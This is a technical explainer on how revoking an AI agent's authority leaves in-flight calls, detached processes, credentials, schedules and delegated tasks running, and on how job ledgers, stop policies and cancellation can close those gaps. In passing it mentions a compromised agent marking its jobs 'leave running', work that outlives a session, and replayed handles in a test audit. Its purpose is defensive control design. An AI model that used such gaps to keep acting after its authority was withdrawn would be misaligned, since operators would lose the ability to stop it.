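# What Revoking an AI Agent's Authority Does to Tool Calls and Background Jobs Already Running

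## What revocation stops and what it leaves running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, which are functions that read files, change database records, send email or start jobs on other machines. A *session* is one run of an agent, together with the authority someone granted for it. *Revocation* withdraws that authority. An operator may revoke a session because the task is over, an approval it depended on has lapsed, or the agent is doing something it should not. The operator usually wants the agent to stop having effects on the world, but revocation only makes its later tool calls fail. By itself, revocation does not stop work that another system has already accepted or undo work that has finished.

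The gap is wide because agents now run for hours, hand tasks to other agents and leave scheduled jobs behind. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, describes cases that a check on the first call cannot settle: a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, a cached result can remain available after access to its source is lost, and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. A *background job* is work that continues without the agent waiting for it. An *in-flight call* is a tool call that the agent has sent but that has not yet returned a result. Both can continue after a revocation, and a few lines of code can show why.

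### The revocable wrapper

An agent reaches a tool through a *tool handle*, a reference on which it makes its calls. The handle can lead to a *revocable wrapper*, a forwarding object that sits between the agent and the tool and whose link to the tool an operator can cut. In outline:

```
wrapper for the database tool:
    link = database tool

    call(request):
        tool = link
        if tool is empty: refuse
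        return tool.run(request)

    revoke():
        link = empty
```

Suppose the agent requests a database update at 13:59:40 that takes 60 seconds. The wrapper reads its link, finds the database tool there and passes the request on. The database then does the work, and the wrapper only has to return the result. At 14:00:00 the operator runs `revoke()`, which empties the link. If the agent makes another call at 14:00:05, the wrapper reads the empty link and refuses. The update still finishes at 14:00:40, because nothing reads the link again for that call.

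A stricter wrapper could withhold the result of the update from the agent, but the rows in the database would still change. Alternatively, `revoke()` could perform a *drain*, in which the wrapper admits no new calls and waits until every forwarded call has returned. The operator would then learn that no call is in flight, but 40 seconds late and with the update already applied. To prevent the update, someone has to send a message to the database itself.

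Revoking access at the wrapper also requires that the agent have no other route to the tool. Some tools return credentials, such as a signed download link or a key to a cloud account, that the agent can use without the wrapper. Revocation does not remove anything the model has already read.

### A controlled test of revoked handles

Within those limits the mechanism works, and *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests it under controlled conditions with PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. A written task contract lists the files and commands the agent can use at the start, the extra ones it may request, and the events that end each extra permission. In the running example, the agent is adding a timeout setting to one source file when it finds that it must also edit a second. It requests access, and PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing the second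 file. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws those handles.

Each handle is an opaque reference that PORTICO looks up on its own side and checks against the task, the file, the kind of access and the *epoch*, a counter attached to the authority that lets the monitor recognise requests from a period that has ended. PORTICO refuses an agent that replays an old handle or relies only on remembering the file's path. The model cannot open or close a permission by writing that a subgoal is complete, because only trusted events count, such as the result of a test run that PORTICO launched.

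Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a version that started with the same permissions and granted the same extras at the same turns, but never withdrew them. When the agent tried to read the file again after its permission should have ended, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the version without revocation allowed the read in all 10. Both completed the task in every run and stayed within its scope. In a separate audit that replayed old handles to attempt six forbidden file writes, the version without revocation carried out all six and PORTICO carried out none. The results were the same in six cases where a live model used a handle properly once and was then told to use it again after the permission had ended.

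A system that never revokes permissions will always allow reuse, so these figures don't estimate how often agents attempt it. Santos-Grueiro also treats repeated runs of one episode as reproducibility checks, not independent samples. The comparison does show that revocation, and nothing else in PORTICO, produced the refusals. Revocation also reduced task completion. Across 42 pairings of a task contract with a model on real code repositories, PORTICO completed 31, while the non-revoking version completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or offered no trusted way to renew it, and some models never requested a new one.

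The more serious limit for anyone who has to stop a running agent is that the test harness handled the agent's requests one at a time, so no call was in flight when a permission ended. Santos-Grueiro states that a system with concurrent calls must either put the revocation and the effect in a strict order or check the handle again immediately before the effect. Otherwise, revocation prevents only new decisions, and calls that the monitor has already permitted go through, as the 60-second database update did.

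### From proposal to commit

How much a revocation can still do depends on how far the action has progressed. One example is an email that the agent is due to send through a mail service at 14:00:30.

At first the email is only *proposed*, meaning the model has produced the call but the wrapper has not yet forwarded it. Revoking the agent's authority at this stage stops the email, because the wrapper blocks the call and no message exists outside the session.

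Once the mail service has stored the message in its queue, the email is *accepted*. The service returns a message number, and the agent's call has finished successfully. Revoking the session now leaves the message in the queue. To stop the email, someone has to take a separate action, such as deleting the queued message, unless the service was set up beforehand to check the session's authority again before sending.

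At 14:00:30 a worker at the mail service takes the message from the queue and connects to the recipient's server. The email is now *executing*, and a cancellation may or may not arrive in time. If the connection fails before an acknowledgement comes back, the sender may not know whether it did. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out that an executing task may also have already delegated credentials to something else. Their paper, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, sets out a protocol for retiring one grant of authority across several services. It defines a *carrier* as anything that can still cause an effect under the session's authority, whether a job, a credential, a queued message or a timer.

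Once the recipient's server accepts an email, the email is *committed*, and neither revocation nor cancellation can stop it. Sending a second email to apologize is a new action and needs its own authority.

The *commit point* is the last moment at which anyone can still prevent the effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls it the effect frontier and stresses that it can come before the operation returns or reports completion. For example, a database may commit a change and then lose its connection, so the agent receives an error even though the change was made. For the queued email, the call reports success well before the commit point. The result a call returns is therefore poor evidence of whether the effect can still be prevented.

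Every effect also has its own commit point. If the database applies the 60-second update as a single transaction, it commits once, at the end. If it splits the update into a thousand batches, it commits after each one, so some rows will already have changed permanently if authority is revoked at the 20-second mark.

Zhu and Wang draw their line slightly differently, at the point after which an effect can proceed without another authorization decision. For the email, these two points can be far apart. If the mail service never checks authority after accepting a message, the last authorization decision happens at acceptance. From then until the message is sent, withdrawing permission has no effect, but an operator can still delete the message.

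A check made just before an action can catch a revocation only if it tests whether the approval is still valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment. The owner then revokes the deployment's only approval. The service compares the version it is about to deploy with the version in the request, finds them identical, and deploys without checking whether the approval is still valid.

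### Three claims behind the word "revoked"

A report that a session "is revoked" can mean any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

- *No new use*: every service will refuse any request that someone makes from now on under the session's authority.
- *No forbidden effect*: nothing authorized earlier can still reach an effect that the operator's policy rejects.
- *Quiescence*: all work under the session's authority has stopped, and no carrier of that authority can cause a further effect of any kind.

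Quiescence in this sense implies the other two claims, since a working handle or credential is itself a carrier. The other two claims do not imply quiescence. *When Does Authorization End?* uses the word only for work already issued under a grant, so quiescence in that paper does not establish whether new requests would succeed.

Refusing new requests does not stop requests already in progress. Santos-Grueiro showed this on Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages across several servers. He paused a write after a server had authorized it, waited until every server had applied the deletion of the permission, and then released the write, which Kafka stored. At that moment, Kafka satisfied "no new use" but not "no forbidden effect" or quiescence.

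If an agent is between tasks, with no pending calls, jobs or schedules, nothing authorized earlier can do any harm. But its handle still works, and its next call will succeed. An operator who checks only for outstanding work may wrongly conclude that the session is closed.

A system can guarantee both "no new use" and "no forbidden effect" without reaching quiescence. Suppose a reviewer approves one exact version of a code change, and the agent asks GitHub to merge it only if it is still the approved version, a condition GitHub's API supports. The operator then revokes the agent's handle while the merge is under way. The merge keeps running after the revocation, but it can only end with the approved version in place or with a refusal.

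That example assumes the operator still wants the approved merge, which is reasonable after a routine end of task. But if the operator revoked the session because an attacker had been steering the agent, the policy may well forbid every effect after revocation, including approved ones. The merge is then forbidden, and showing that no forbidden effect remains possible takes nearly as much work as showing quiescence. Whoever reports a revocation should therefore say which policy it was meant to enforce.

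Quiescence also can't be judged by whether machines are idle or busy. Zhu and Wang observe that a stored credential, a timer or a prepared operation can still commit when every process is inactive. The processes on a busy machine may be working under some other, valid authority.

All three claims concern future effects, and none involves rolling back past ones. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, effects that a service accepted before its cut-off remain historical facts, and counteracting them is a separate task that needs its own authorization. The protocol also doesn't promise to erase information that someone has already seen. Santos-Grueiro judges safety at every step of a run, so a forbidden effect remains a violation even if a later action cancels it out.

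### Seven items outstanding at 14:00:00

In an invented example, a company's agent has been working all day with access to a customer database, a build machine, a cloud account, email and payments. At 14:00:00 an operator revokes its session by cutting every tool handle, with seven items still outstanding.

| Item | Position at 14:00:00 | What follows if nobody does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| A | A 60-second database update began at 13:59:40 | The database finishes the update at 14:00:40 |
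| B | A build process has a detached child, which keeps running when its parent ends | The child goes on writing files and making network requests |
| C | A cloud job holds a one-hour credential issued at 13:30 | The job can make new requests until 14:30 |
| D | A schedule fires at 02:00 | A new job starts twelve hours after the revocation |
| E | A customer email is in a queue for 14:00:30 | The mail service sends it |
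| F | A remote worker serves this session and a second, valid one | The worker continues with the work of both |
| G | The payment provider confirmed a $400 refund at 13:58 | The refund stands |

Cutting the handles blocks the agent's next call but leaves all seven rows as they are. It does not establish "no new use" either, because the cloud job can keep making requests with its own credential and the schedule will start work that did not exist at the time of the revocation. An operator who reports at 14:00:01 that the session can do nothing new is therefore wrong.

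The email can still be prevented for 30 seconds, and the database update can be stopped for 40 if the database applies it as one transaction. The cloud job's credential expires at 14:30, half an hour later, unless something renews it, and a request that the cloud provider accepts at 14:29 may keep running after that. The schedule can be cancelled until 02:00, but by then everyone involved may have forgotten it. It is also the hardest item to notice, because a schedule that has not fired has no process to appear in the build machine's process list, as the detached child does.

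The remote worker is a problem for a different reason, and Zhu and Wang's main counterexample involves a similar one. Work under the first authority has left a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives a successful response to its cancellation, revokes the token that started the work and sees the local process exit. These signals are accurate, but they show only that an endpoint accepted a cancellation, an issuer stopped honouring one named token, and one process ended. The message remains in the queue, and the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real commitment.

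Killing the worker would close that path but also break the second session, whose authority is valid. Leaving the worker alone would let the revoked session's work continue inside a process that looks legitimate. The worker therefore has to stop the work it is doing only for the revoked session. If the second session independently has authority for the same work, Zhu and Wang allow that work to continue, but only after a new authorization decision that does not rely on the revoked grant.

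The refund is the only item with nothing left to stop, because it committed two minutes before the revocation. The money may take days to reach the customer's card, but Zhu and Wang count settlement after acceptance as part of the same commitment, so the refund is already committed despite the delay. Recovering the $400 takes a *compensating transaction*, a new action that counteracts the refund without erasing it. That transaction needs authority from a source other than the session the operator has just revoked.

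## Recording who owns each job and how it should end

An operator would have the table of seven items at 14:00:00 only if software had been filling it in all day. The agent may have crashed, and the cloud provider's console may list a job without showing which agent started it. The operator needs a *job ledger*, a durable record of every carrier, which session started it and how to stop it.

The wrapper that forwards the agent's calls is the natural place to write the ledger, because it handles every launch made through a tool. The ledger belongs in a database outside the session, where it survives an agent crash and a compromised agent cannot delete its own rows.

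### What a ledger row contains

This is how a row might look for item C, the cloud job with a one-hour credential.

| Field | Entry for the cloud job | Use at revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Job identifier | `job-412`, which the wrapper chose | Identifies the job before the provider has named it |
| Session and epoch | `session-81`, epoch 7 | Finds every job that started under the revoked authority |
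| Parent job | `job-409` | Finds work that the session's jobs started in turn |
| Provider's identifier | `run-9f3c`, with account and region | Goes into the provider's cancel call |
| Credential held | `cred-77`, expires at 14:30 | Shows what to withdraw, and when it lapses anyway |
| Stop method | The provider's cancel call, under the operator's own credential | Gives the operator a way to act |
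| Stop policy | Request cancellation, then stop at once after five minutes | Settles how gently to act |
| Deadline | 15:00 | Exposes a job that has run too long, even if nobody revoked it |
| Undo action | Delete the output files in `job-412/` | Gives a starting point for repairing finished work |

The stop method has to work without the session's authority. If the job can only be canceled through one of the session's tool handles, revoking the session also removes the ability to stop the job. The credential field should hold an identifier and an expiry time, never the secret itself, because anyone who can read the ledger could use the secret to act as the job. The wrapper should fill in the undo action at launch, while the information it depends on, such as the old value of a setting, is still available.

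A schedule needs its own row, and each job it starts needs a separate row that names the schedule as its parent. Otherwise an operator could stop tonight's run and leave tomorrow's scheduled.

The carrier record in Zhu and Wang's protocol has several of these fields, plus the exact operation the carrier still has to perform and a limit on its effects. It also has a state, which can be *unknown*. If the only options were "running" and "finished", whoever keeps the ledger would have to guess whenever a launch went wrong.

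A row never gives a job permission to continue. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for a runtime that supervises long-lived agents, applies this rule to all of the runtime's records. They can help someone explain or recover an operation, but they cannot replace a permission check.

### Launching a job without losing track of it

The wrapper should launch a job in this order:

1. Write the intention: save a row with the job identifier, session, epoch and stop policy, and mark it *intended*.
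2. Start the job at the provider.
3. Record the identifier that the provider returns, and mark the row *running*.

The wrapper writes the intention before it starts the job, so every job launched through it has a row, though the row may be incomplete. If the wrapper started the job first and crashed before writing the row, the job would be running with no row.

A crash between the last two steps can still leave the wrapper unable to determine whether the job started. Suppose the wrapper saves the row for `job-412` at 13:30:00. At 13:30:01 the cloud provider accepts the request and names the job `run-9f3c`, but the wrapper crashes before it can save that name. When it restarts, it finds a recorded intention with no provider identifier, as it would if it had crashed before sending the request. The job may run on unrecorded if the wrapper treats it as never started and leaves it alone, but starting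 it again may produce two jobs.

After this kind of crash, Crossplane stops work on the affected resource until a person has investigated. Crossplane is software that creates cloud resources to match records in Kubernetes, a system for running programs on a cluster of machines. According to Crossplane's *Managed Resources*, which covers version 1.20, it saves a "create pending" time just before it creates a resource, then saves the resource's name and a time of success or failure in a single update. If the pending time is the most recent, Crossplane may have created a resource without saving its name, which the documentation calls a leaked resource. In the documentation's example of a virtual network, the success time is 34 seconds after the pending time, so the window for such a crash can be long.

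Halting prevents duplicates, but it does nothing about a leaked job that is already running. The documentation's sample warning had repeated 19 times over 19 hours, and an operator who has just revoked a session cannot wait that long. *Agent libOS* also guards against duplicates, by saving the intention before calling a provider and never blindly repeating the call after a crash. It can request a receipt from the provider, but only if the connection has a function for that. Otherwise, it leaves the outcome as unknown.

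The problem is smaller if the wrapper can choose the job's name. According to Kubernetes' *ObjectMeta*, a name must be unique within its namespace, and one of the main purposes of a name is to make creation requests safe to repeat. If the wrapper names the job `job-412`, it can look for that name after a crash, and a second attempt to create the job will fail while the first job still exists. This protection ends once someone deletes the first job, because the name can then be reused.

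A revocation can also arrive in the middle of a launch. If the wrapper writes the intention at 13:59:59 and the operator revokes the session at 14:00:00, the start request may still reach the provider at 14:00:01. Checking the epoch again just before step 2 narrows the gap, but the request may already be on its way when the revocation arrives. The operator therefore has to treat every row marked *intended* as a job that may be running.

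### Finding unrecorded jobs at the provider

Many providers let the caller attach tags, which are short pieces of text, to a job. The wrapper should put the job identifier and session into tags in the same request that starts the job. If it added them in a second request, a crash between the two would leave the job untagged. Cluster API, a tool for managing Kubernetes clusters, applies the same principle to ownership. Its *Owner References* guidelines require every object to have an owner from creation, so that none leaks, and allow a more suitable owner to replace the first later.

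The wrapper must also use tags that the provider can search. Kubernetes has two kinds of free-form tag, labels and annotations, and the wrapper must use labels because a query can't select objects by annotation.

A small program, the *reconciler*, can then ask the provider every few minutes for all jobs that carry the company's agent tags and compare the answer with the ledger. It may find three kinds of mismatch:

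- A tagged job matches a row that has no provider's identifier. The reconciler fills in the identifier. If someone has revoked the session in the meantime, it also applies the row's stop policy.
- A tagged job has no row. The ledger may have lost data, or someone may have started the job outside the wrapper. The reconciler creates a row with the state *unknown* and alerts the operator.
- An *intended* row has no job at the provider. The job may never have started, or it may have finished and dropped off the list. The provider may also take a while to list new jobs, so one empty answer does not settle the matter.

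In the example, the reconciler finds `run-9f3c` with the tag `job-412` and completes the row, so the crash at 13:30:02 leaves the row incomplete only until the next listing. If listings run every five minutes, a revocation could still miss a job that started four minutes earlier. The operator should therefore trigger one listing immediately on revoking and another after the provider has had time to catch up.

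Tags can disappear too. Cluster API warns that some tools, including the backup tool Velero, may delete owner references, and it recommends restoring them. A search by tag would miss a job that has lost its tags, so the reconciler should occasionally list every job in the account and report any it cannot match. It also has to cover every account and region the agent can reach, since a listing in one region will not show jobs in another.

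### Choosing how a job should end

It is best to decide how a job should end when launching it, because whoever writes the launch code knows what a half-finished job leaves behind, while an operator facing a misbehaving agent may have only seconds to decide. There are five policies to choose from.

- *Stop at once.* The operator kills the job without giving it a chance to clean up. This suits a job that does no harm when half finished, such as a report written to a temporary file. It also suits a job that does more harm every second, such as an export of customer data to an unknown address.
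- *Request cancellation.* The job receives a message and stops in its own way, so it can release locks and delete temporary files. It may also take an hour or ignore the message, which is why the policy needs a time limit. Kubernetes, for example, can ask a program to end and then kill it 30 seconds later.
- *Drain.* The job finishes the work it has already accepted and takes on no more. This suits work that is dangerous to interrupt, at the price of further effects after the revocation.
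- *Leave running.* Nobody touches the job. This suits work that the operator still wants, such as a database backup. While the job uses the revoked authority, however, it remains a carrier, and the session cannot reach quiescence.
- *Transfer to another owner.* The job continues under the authority of someone else, who becomes responsible for it. If the 02:00 schedule produces invoices that the company needs, the finance department can take it over.

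Stopping a job immediately can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose an agent's job is to move 200,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one, and customers cannot log in until it is done. The first step copies each record and deletes the original. The second step takes five seconds and switches the company's website to the new table. The first step ends at 14:00:00. If the operator kills the job then, the website keeps reading the old, empty table, and nobody can log in until someone finds the cause. If the operator lets the job drain, customers can log in again at 14:00:05.

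A job can drain only if the rest of the revocation allows it. The second step needs the job's database credential, so an operator who withdraws that credential at 14:00:00 stops the job before the second step can finish, which is the worst point to stop it, even if its row specifies draining. The ledger must also treat the two steps as one job. If the second step starts as a new job with its own row, a drain that blocks new work will let the first step finish and then block the second.

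The right choice can change as the job progresses. Stopping immediately does no harm if no records have moved yet. The choice also depends on why the agent's authority was revoked. If an attacker has been steering the agent, the new table may contain altered records, and switching the website to it could be worse than an outage. The operator would then stop the job, check the data, and complete or reverse the move under separate authority. A job's row may therefore need two policies, one for a routine end and another for a suspected compromise.

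Each tool's configuration can set the policy, and the agent should be able to request only a stricter one. If the agent could choose any policy, a compromised agent could mark every job *leave running*.

### Parent-close policies in Temporal

Temporal runs long programs, which it calls workflows, and resumes them after a crash. A workflow can start other workflows as its children. Each child can have its own *Parent Close Policy*, which sets what happens to the child when its parent closes, for instance by completing, failing or timing out. The policy has three options, which match three of the ledger's policies.

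| Temporal's policy | What happens when the parent closes | Ledger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate (the default) | Temporal ends the child by force | Stop at once |
| Request Cancel | Temporal sends the child a cancellation request | Request cancellation |
| Abandon | The child carries on unaffected | Leave running |

A parent can therefore terminate a web search and abandon a backup. None of the three policies is a drain, because even Abandon, which lets a child finish its work, doesn't stop it from taking on more. Abandon also doesn't assign the child a new owner, so the ledger has to list one if the job needs one.

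Temporal handles a child workflow the same way whatever the reason its parent closed, as a reply in the forum thread *Parent and child workflow close policy* explains. It has no separate setting for a compromised parent, so an operator who wants harsher treatment in that case must use the ledger to find the children and stop them directly. Amazon's Simple Workflow Service has the same three options, but according to AWS's *childPolicy* they apply when someone explicitly terminates the parent or when it times out. Anyone who relies on such a policy needs to check which endings trigger it, because cutting an agent's tool handles does not by itself close a workflow and so may not trigger the policy.

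Leaving the parent to cancel its children is less reliable. With one cancellation setting in Temporal's Java library, a cancellation request may never reach the child if the parent exits before delivery. The library's documentation recommends setting the parent-close policy to Request Cancel to reduce that risk.

These policies cover only child workflows. If a child starts a job through a cloud provider's API, that job has no parent-close policy, and terminating the child may leave the job running. The job therefore needs its own row in the ledger, with a stop method.

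### Owners and dependents in Kubernetes

Kubernetes stores ownership on the owned object, which it calls a dependent. According to Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents*, each dependent has a field that gives its owner's name and UID. The UID is an identifier that Kubernetes never reuses, so a new object that takes an old object's name does not acquire the old one's dependents. Kubernetes fills in this field automatically in common cases, including for jobs that a schedule creates.

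Whoever deletes an owner can choose what happens to its dependents. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* sets out three options:

- In *foreground* deletion, Kubernetes marks the owner for deletion, deletes the dependents it knows about, and removes the owner last.
- In *background* deletion, the default, Kubernetes removes the owner immediately and cleans up the dependents afterwards.
- In *orphan* deletion, Kubernetes removes the owner and leaves the dependents in place.

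After a background deletion, the operator can't conclude from the owner's disappearance that its dependents have stopped, because they may still be running. Foreground deletion gives a better signal, but it can also miss dependents. A dependent delays the owner's removal only if it has the `blockOwnerDeletion` setting and Kubernetes' cleanup program has it in memory, which may not include objects created during the deletion. A job ledger can similarly miss jobs launched during a revocation, so the operator has to block new launches before relying on the list.

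Kubernetes also limits who can delay a deletion. A user needs permission to delete the owner to turn on `blockOwnerDeletion`. The same reasoning supports preventing an agent from choosing a lenient stop policy for its own jobs.

Deleting a record doesn't always delete what it describes. In Crossplane 1.20, deleting a resource's record also deletes the cloud resource by default, but one setting can be changed to Orphan, which leaves the resource running. A second setting, which lists the actions Crossplane may take, can override the first. If someone has customized that list and it includes deletion, Crossplane deletes the resource despite the Orphan setting. A ledger row should stay in place until the job has ended, even if other records of the job have been deleted.

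### Jobs with more than one owner

Two records can refer to the same cloud resource. Upbound, a company that supports Crossplane users, describes the danger in *How do I prevent duplicate resource adoption*. If two records manage one database and someone deletes the first record, Crossplane may delete the database while the second record still depends on it. A job ledger can avoid this by keeping one row for each real job and listing all its owners there.

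Kubernetes allows an object to have several owners and garbage-collects it only when all of them are gone. This rule prevents accidental deletion but does not determine whether a job still has the authority to run.

Item F, the remote worker that serves two sessions, shows why. Suppose that at 14:00:00 it is running three jobs: exporting a customer list for the revoked session under grant A, preparing an invoice for the second session under grant B, and rebuilding a search index that both sessions requested. The export has to stop because it depends only on A, while the invoice should continue because it depends only on B. The index rebuild started under A, but B would also have been enough to authorize it.

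Deleting everything below the revoked session would stop the index rebuild, and also the invoice if the ledger treats the worker as a single job. Keeping every job that has another owner, without examining each one, would let the rebuild continue under grant A after that grant was withdrawn. Zhu and Wang call this laundering authority.

The ledger avoids both errors by recording more than a list of owners. For each job, it holds every minimal set of grants that would authorize the job. A set is minimal if removing any grant from it would leave too little authority. The ledger also records which of these sets the job is using. If the job is using a set that includes A, the effect of revoking A depends on which other sets could authorize the job.

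| Sets of grants that each suffice | What can happen when the operator revokes A |
|---|---|
| {A} | The job has to stop |
| {A}, {B} | The job can continue if it switches to B |
| {A, B} | The job has to stop, because B alone is not enough |
| {A, C}, {B, C} | The job can continue if it switches to B and C together |

A plain list of owners would show "A and B" for both the second and third rows. The index rebuild belongs in the second row. A job that combines customer records available only under A with payment records available only under B belongs in the third. Kubernetes' rule for multiple owners would keep both jobs when A is removed, although only the index rebuild would still be authorized to run.

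### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

A record of who has access now is not enough to determine which jobs must stop after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this, opening with the example of a scheduled data export. An organization grants access to a manager, the manager grants it to an agent, and the agent schedules the export. The organization may also have granted the agent access directly. The manager and the agent have the same access today whether or not it did. But when the organization revokes the manager's grant, the export may go ahead only if the agent has that direct grant, and otherwise has to stop.

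They also calculate how many different histories can look alike. Suppose an organization and *N* agents form a chain in which each member grants access to the next, so every agent has access. Each member could also grant access directly to someone further down the chain. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible grants of this kind, and adding one doesn't change who can currently reach whom. Yet for each of them, some later series of revocations would leave it as the only grant preserving an agent's access.

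With 10 agents, there are 45 such grants and 2<sup>45</sup> combinations of them, or about 35 trillion. A table of current access looks the same for every combination. Recording which combination exists takes only 45 bits, one for each grant. The ledger has to preserve which grants support which others, since nobody can recover that from the permissions alone.

The system should not rely on a language model's notes to fill the gap either. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of cases that looked alike but needed opposite answers, along with an extract of the events no longer than 256 tokens (short pieces of text). The models answered both cases correctly in 0 to 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they answered both correctly in 15 or 16 pairs. The second condition tests only whether the models use an answer they are given,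 but revocation needs no more than that from the agent, because trusted software works out from the ledger whether a job may continue and gives the agent the decision.

### Switching a shared job to another grant

The existence of a second sufficient set does not by itself allow a job to continue. The system has to switch the job to that set, which Zhu and Wang call *rebinding*. In a single transaction, it does the following:

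1. It checks that the new set excludes the revoked grant and that every grant in the new set is still valid.
2. It makes a fresh authorization decision for the job under the new set.
3. It keeps the job's remaining operation and the limits on its effects exactly as they were.
4. It replaces the old set and epoch on the job's record and issues a receipt that works only once.

For the index rebuild, this means replacing A with B while the job keeps building the same index in the same place. If the second session has permission to search the index but not to rebuild it, B is insufficient and the job has to stop.

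The steps have to form one transaction because a grant can change between them. If the system checked B at 14:00:01 and updated the record at 14:00:02, someone could revoke the second session in between, and the job would move to a grant that was no longer valid. If the system removed A and crashed before adding B, valid work would have no authority. With a single transaction, the record shows either A or B. If the switch fails, the record still shows A, and the operator stops the job as they would the customer export.

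Jobs started by the index rebuild do not automatically move with it from A to B. Each one needs to be switched separately or in the same transaction, because a child job may depend on A even when its parent no longer does. The worker also needs a credential issued under B. Otherwise, the ledger would show the new grant while the running job kept using the old one.

A planned transfer to another owner can follow the same steps. If the finance department takes over the 02:00 schedule, it supplies its own grant, and the system makes a new decision under that grant. Changing only the owner's name on the row would leave the schedule running under the revoked session's authority.

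Zhu and Wang tested rebinding in a program that kept its ledger in a local file and used no outside services. One job was running under A but could also run under B. Before the switch, they advanced B to its second epoch. The program moved the job to B's current epoch and allowed its effect only under that epoch. In another test, a job that needed both A and B presented only B, and the program refused it.

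Each test was a single case, so the results show that the rules work as code but not that any cloud provider can change a running job's authority. If a provider cannot, the operator has to stop the job and restart it under B, provided the work is safe to repeat.

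## Cancelling tool calls and delegated tasks

A cancellation is a request to stop work that has already begun. Revoking a session does not send one, so the operator, or software acting for the operator, has to send one for every call still running. Some of those calls will have started other calls.

### How a cancellation travels

Suppose the company's agent asks a second agent for a sales report. The second agent searches a file store while running a long database query. The work forms a tree, with the session at the top, the report below it, and the search and the query at the bottom. The query keeps the database busy, but the operator may know only about the report.

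The cancellation has to travel down this tree one level at a time. Each program that receives it should do the following, in order:

1. Start no new calls.
2. Send a cancellation to every call it has running.
3. Wait until each of those calls has ended or a time limit has passed.
4. Report to its caller which calls ended and which did not.

If the reporting agent cancels the search before it stops making new calls, its model may treat the cancelled search as an error and try again. If the agent exits before cancelling the search and the query, both keep running, and perhaps nobody else knows their identifiers. If it doesn't wait for the query to stop, the operator hears that the report is cancelled while the query is still running. The query is then an *orphan*, which is work that continues after its caller has ended or been told that the work was cancelled.

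The operator can also use the job ledger to cancel each listed job directly. But if the reporting agent belongs to another company, the ledger doesn't list its search and query.

### Structured concurrency inside one program

Within a single program, the programming language can handle most of these steps. *Structured concurrency* is the rule that no task may outlive the scope, or block of code, that started it. In outline:

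```
open scope:
    start search_files()
    start query_database()
close scope          # waits here until both have ended
write_report()
```

The program cannot reach `write_report()` while either task is running. If the scope is cancelled, it passes the cancellation to both tasks, waits while they clean up, and only then reports to its caller that it has stopped. Scopes can contain other scopes, so one cancellation at the top reaches every task below it without the programmer having to keep a list of tasks. Python has offered such scopes, called task groups, since version 3.11.

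The rule depends on tasks responding to cancellation. Python cancels a task by raising an error inside it the next time it pauses, for instance to wait for a network reply. An *async* tool can stop at such a pause. A *blocking* tool never pauses this way, so frameworks usually run it on a *worker thread*, a separate line of execution in the same program. Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside, so the scope can either wait for the thread, which holds up the caller, or abandon it, which lets the work continue after the scope ends. Python's standard function for running a blocking tool from async code abandons the thread, while Trio, an independent library built around structured concurrency, waits by default.

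A scope also can't cancel work outside its own program. When `query_database()` sends its query to another machine, the scope can cancel the local task waiting for the answer, but the database keeps running the query unless it receives a separate cancel request.

### Early remedies for orphaned remote calls

A *remote procedure call* runs a function on another machine as if it were local. If the calling machine crashes during the call, the other machine keeps working on a result that nobody will collect. This leftover work is called an orphan, and it is an old problem. Bruce Nelson's doctoral thesis *Remote Procedure Call* (1981) is usually cited as the source of four remedies.

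| Remedy | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The caller logs each call to disk before making it. After a crash it reads the log and kills whatever is still running. | A disk write for every call. The log does not list calls that the orphan made in turn, and a kill message cannot reach a disconnected machine. |
| Reincarnation | The restarted caller announces a new epoch, and other machines kill remote work from earlier epochs. | Healthy work dies with the orphans. A disconnected machine misses the announcement, although the old epoch number gives its late replies away. |
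| Gentle reincarnation | On hearing the announcement, each machine looks for the owner of its remote work and kills only work whose owner it cannot find. | Extra messages and delay. Work can die because its owner is briefly unreachable. |
| Expiration | Each call gets a fixed period and has to ask for more time. | Someone has to choose the period, and long jobs have to keep renewing. |

A revocation can use all of these. The job ledger is a form of extermination, and it now adds little delay, since one disk write takes far less time than a language model's reply. Plain reincarnation is too broad for item F, the worker that serves two sessions. Expiration is useful when a machine is cut off, because no message has to reach the orphan. With a five-minute period, every job reaches its limit within five minutes after an operator stops all renewals, but a six-hour job has to renew about 72 times.

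Killing an orphaned task can also leave a file locked, and it won't stop any other work the task has already queued.

### Cancelling a call in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The program that runs the agent is the *client*, and it reaches each tool through a *server*. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, part of the version dated 28 July 2026, lets only the client cancel a tool call. A server may send a cancellation message only to end a stream of change notifications that the client subscribed to. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2025), from the previous version, let either side cancel a request it had issued.

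How the client cancels depends on the connection. Over the web, it closes the response stream, and the server must treat the disconnection as a cancellation. If the server is a local program that communicates through standard input and output, the client sends it a message with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason.

The server should then stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response, though none of this is required. It may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it, or cannot cancel it. Because of network delay, the server may also finish the work and send a result before the cancellation arrives, and the rules require both sides to handle this. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled.

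An operator who sends a cancellation therefore usually cannot tell whether the work stopped. A server that stopped the work sends no response. Over the web, a server that could not stop it has no open stream on which to report that. Over a local connection, a late result may still arrive. The wrapper should withhold that result from the agent, as the rules advise, but log it for the operator as evidence that the call completed.

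A server may be unable to tell a network fault from a deliberate cancellation. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the new version no longer lets a client resume a broken response stream. The client loses the request and must send it again under a new identifier. If the server could not stop the first request, the work may happen twice, and the server cannot tell from the new identifier that the second request is a repeat. After a revocation, the wrapper has to block these repeats, or the client could restart the call that the operator just cancelled.

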